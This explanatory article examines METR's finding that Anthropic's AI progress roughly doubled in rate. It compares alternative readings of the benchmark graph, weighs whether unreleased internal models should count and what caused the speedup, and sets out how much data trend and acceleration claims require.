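Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

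### Redrawing the graph with fewer models

The published graph includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. The three recent models account for the difference mentioned earlier between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5.

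Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. thezvi believes that progress has sped up, but accepts that someone looking only at the public models on the graph, without the internal ones, could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

A jump and a steeper slope are easy to confuse over a short period. For example, an invented index might rise steadily by 14 points a year and also jump once by 6 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spread models from that year has a slope of about 23 points a year, or 1.6 times the true rate. Extending that line would add an extra 9 points to the forecast every year, although the 6-point jump happened only once.

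dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. In one version, progress jumps at Mythos and then continues at 1.63 times the earlier slope. In another, the slope changes ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow for the time researchers need to make use of a better tool, and the factor is 1.69. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, also argues for a jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run. With that allowance he gets about 1.4, according to 80,000 Hours.

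| How the scores are read | Rate afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR: steeper slope from October 2025, internal models included | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation: fewer internal models | 1.7 |
| dprkay: jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| dprkay: jump and new slope at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Ord: one-off jump for the larger training run | 1.4 |
| Public models only, read as a jump and nothing else | About 1 |

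METR's estimate is the highest in the table, but 1.7, 1.69 and 1.63 are all inside its 95% interval. Ord's 1.4 is just outside that interval, though inside the wider range of METR's overall judgment. Progress is speeding up on most of these readings, but they differ on how much of the gain will repeat.

Restricting the comparison to a single product line doesn't reduce the acceleration either. Anthropic's Opus models are smaller than its Mythos models. dprkay finds that without Mythos, the recent models rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the Opus models would overtake the Mythos ones. dprkay suggests that Opus may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, the Opus slope is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress at the frontier, even though it compares similar products.

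dprkay's own view is that progress is now about twice as fast but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. The note also allows that the whole change could be noise, since the error bars are very large. The redrawn graphs can't rule this out, because they contain no scores beyond the ones METR published.

### Should unreleased models count?

Companies do their research with their best internal models, so a study of progress inside a company should include them. Release dates also depend on pricing, safety checks and commercial plans. If Anthropic finished a much better model in July and kept it for its own staff, a chart of public models would show a slowdown that hadn't happened. Internal models are particularly useful for distinguishing a one-time jump from a steeper slope, because they add scores from after the jump.

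However, they may add less information than the same number of independent results would. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and takes them to be variants of the same underlying models. Two variants of one model share most of their random deviation from the trend, so the formula for the slope's error shouldn't count them as independent.

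How far ahead Model 2 appears also depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, puts it only about 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or roughly a month of progress. But Anthropic considers it a noticeable improvement for internal use, and it did much better on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic didn't train it for general use.

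Evaluators also have to date internal and public models by the same event. Suppose a company releases models two months after training ends. If an evaluator dated the public models by release and the latest internal ones by the end of training, a year of progress would seem to take ten months, and the rate would look 20% too high.

The main objection is that outsiders can't run these models or see most of the evidence. Mother Jones reports that this frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, and it disclosed that one of the report's co-authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. These safeguards help readers judge METR's honesty, but they don't let anyone repeat the analysis.

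Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic left in. METR says that the evidence Anthropic left out made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to trust the result somewhat more, but neither critics nor supporters can examine the strongest part of the argument.

Outsiders can check a little with public data. 80,000 Hours reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tried this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by what he found. However, Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a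 similar measure. Anthropic may have sped up more than OpenAI, but the doubling shouldn't be generalized to the whole industry.

### Did rising inputs cause the change?

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with wide uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its evidence on AI's contribution includes informal polls in which staff estimated that they were up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

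According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports a similar objection from sceptics, who say that spending on compute is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

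The two positions conflict less than they seem to. METR ruled out only training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. By dprkay's count, 2 of the 11 researchers METR quotes from its interviews mentioned hiring, both as one of the most important factors. The money Anthropic spends on running Claude for its researchers is both a rising input and a use of AI, so an economist and METR could classify the same spending differently.

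The cause of a speedup doesn't affect whether it happened, but it does affect how long the faster rate will last. If the faster rate depends mostly on spending that grows faster every year, progress should slow when spending stops growing that way. If AI is doing more of the research, each better model could speed up work on the next. Benchmark scores look the same in both cases, so a claim about the cause also needs data on inputs such as spending.

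### The shortest record for each kind of claim

A claim about the level needs no history. An evaluator can support it with one model, provided the tasks represent the work in question and enough of them are longer than the model's horizon.

The example above suggests that a claim about the trend needs at least two years of data and about nine models, all tested on the same tasks or on two suites linked by models tested on both. With a residual spread of 0.6 doublings and a true rate of three doublings a year, that much data narrows the estimate to between 2.3 and 3.7. Three years and 14 models are better. The evaluator should choose the models by a fixed rule, as described in the previous section, and give the reason for the starting date.

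An acceleration claim needs a record of that kind from before the break and another stretch after it:

| Size of the claimed acceleration | Shortest useful record after the break |
|---|---|
| Twofold | About a year |
| 1.5-fold | About 18 months |
| 1.25-fold | More than two years |

These are lower limits, since they assume a new model every three months and ignore shared errors and the choice of break date. The evaluator should also fit a jump with no change in slope, show the result using only public models, and publish how fast the main inputs grew over the same period.

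METR's study of Anthropic had a year of data after October 2025, barely enough to detect a doubling in the rate of improvement. The models that Anthropic finishes from November 2026 on will be a fairer test, because METR has already named the break date. Their scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate if METR is right, or at the old rate from a higher level if Mythos brought only a one-off jump.
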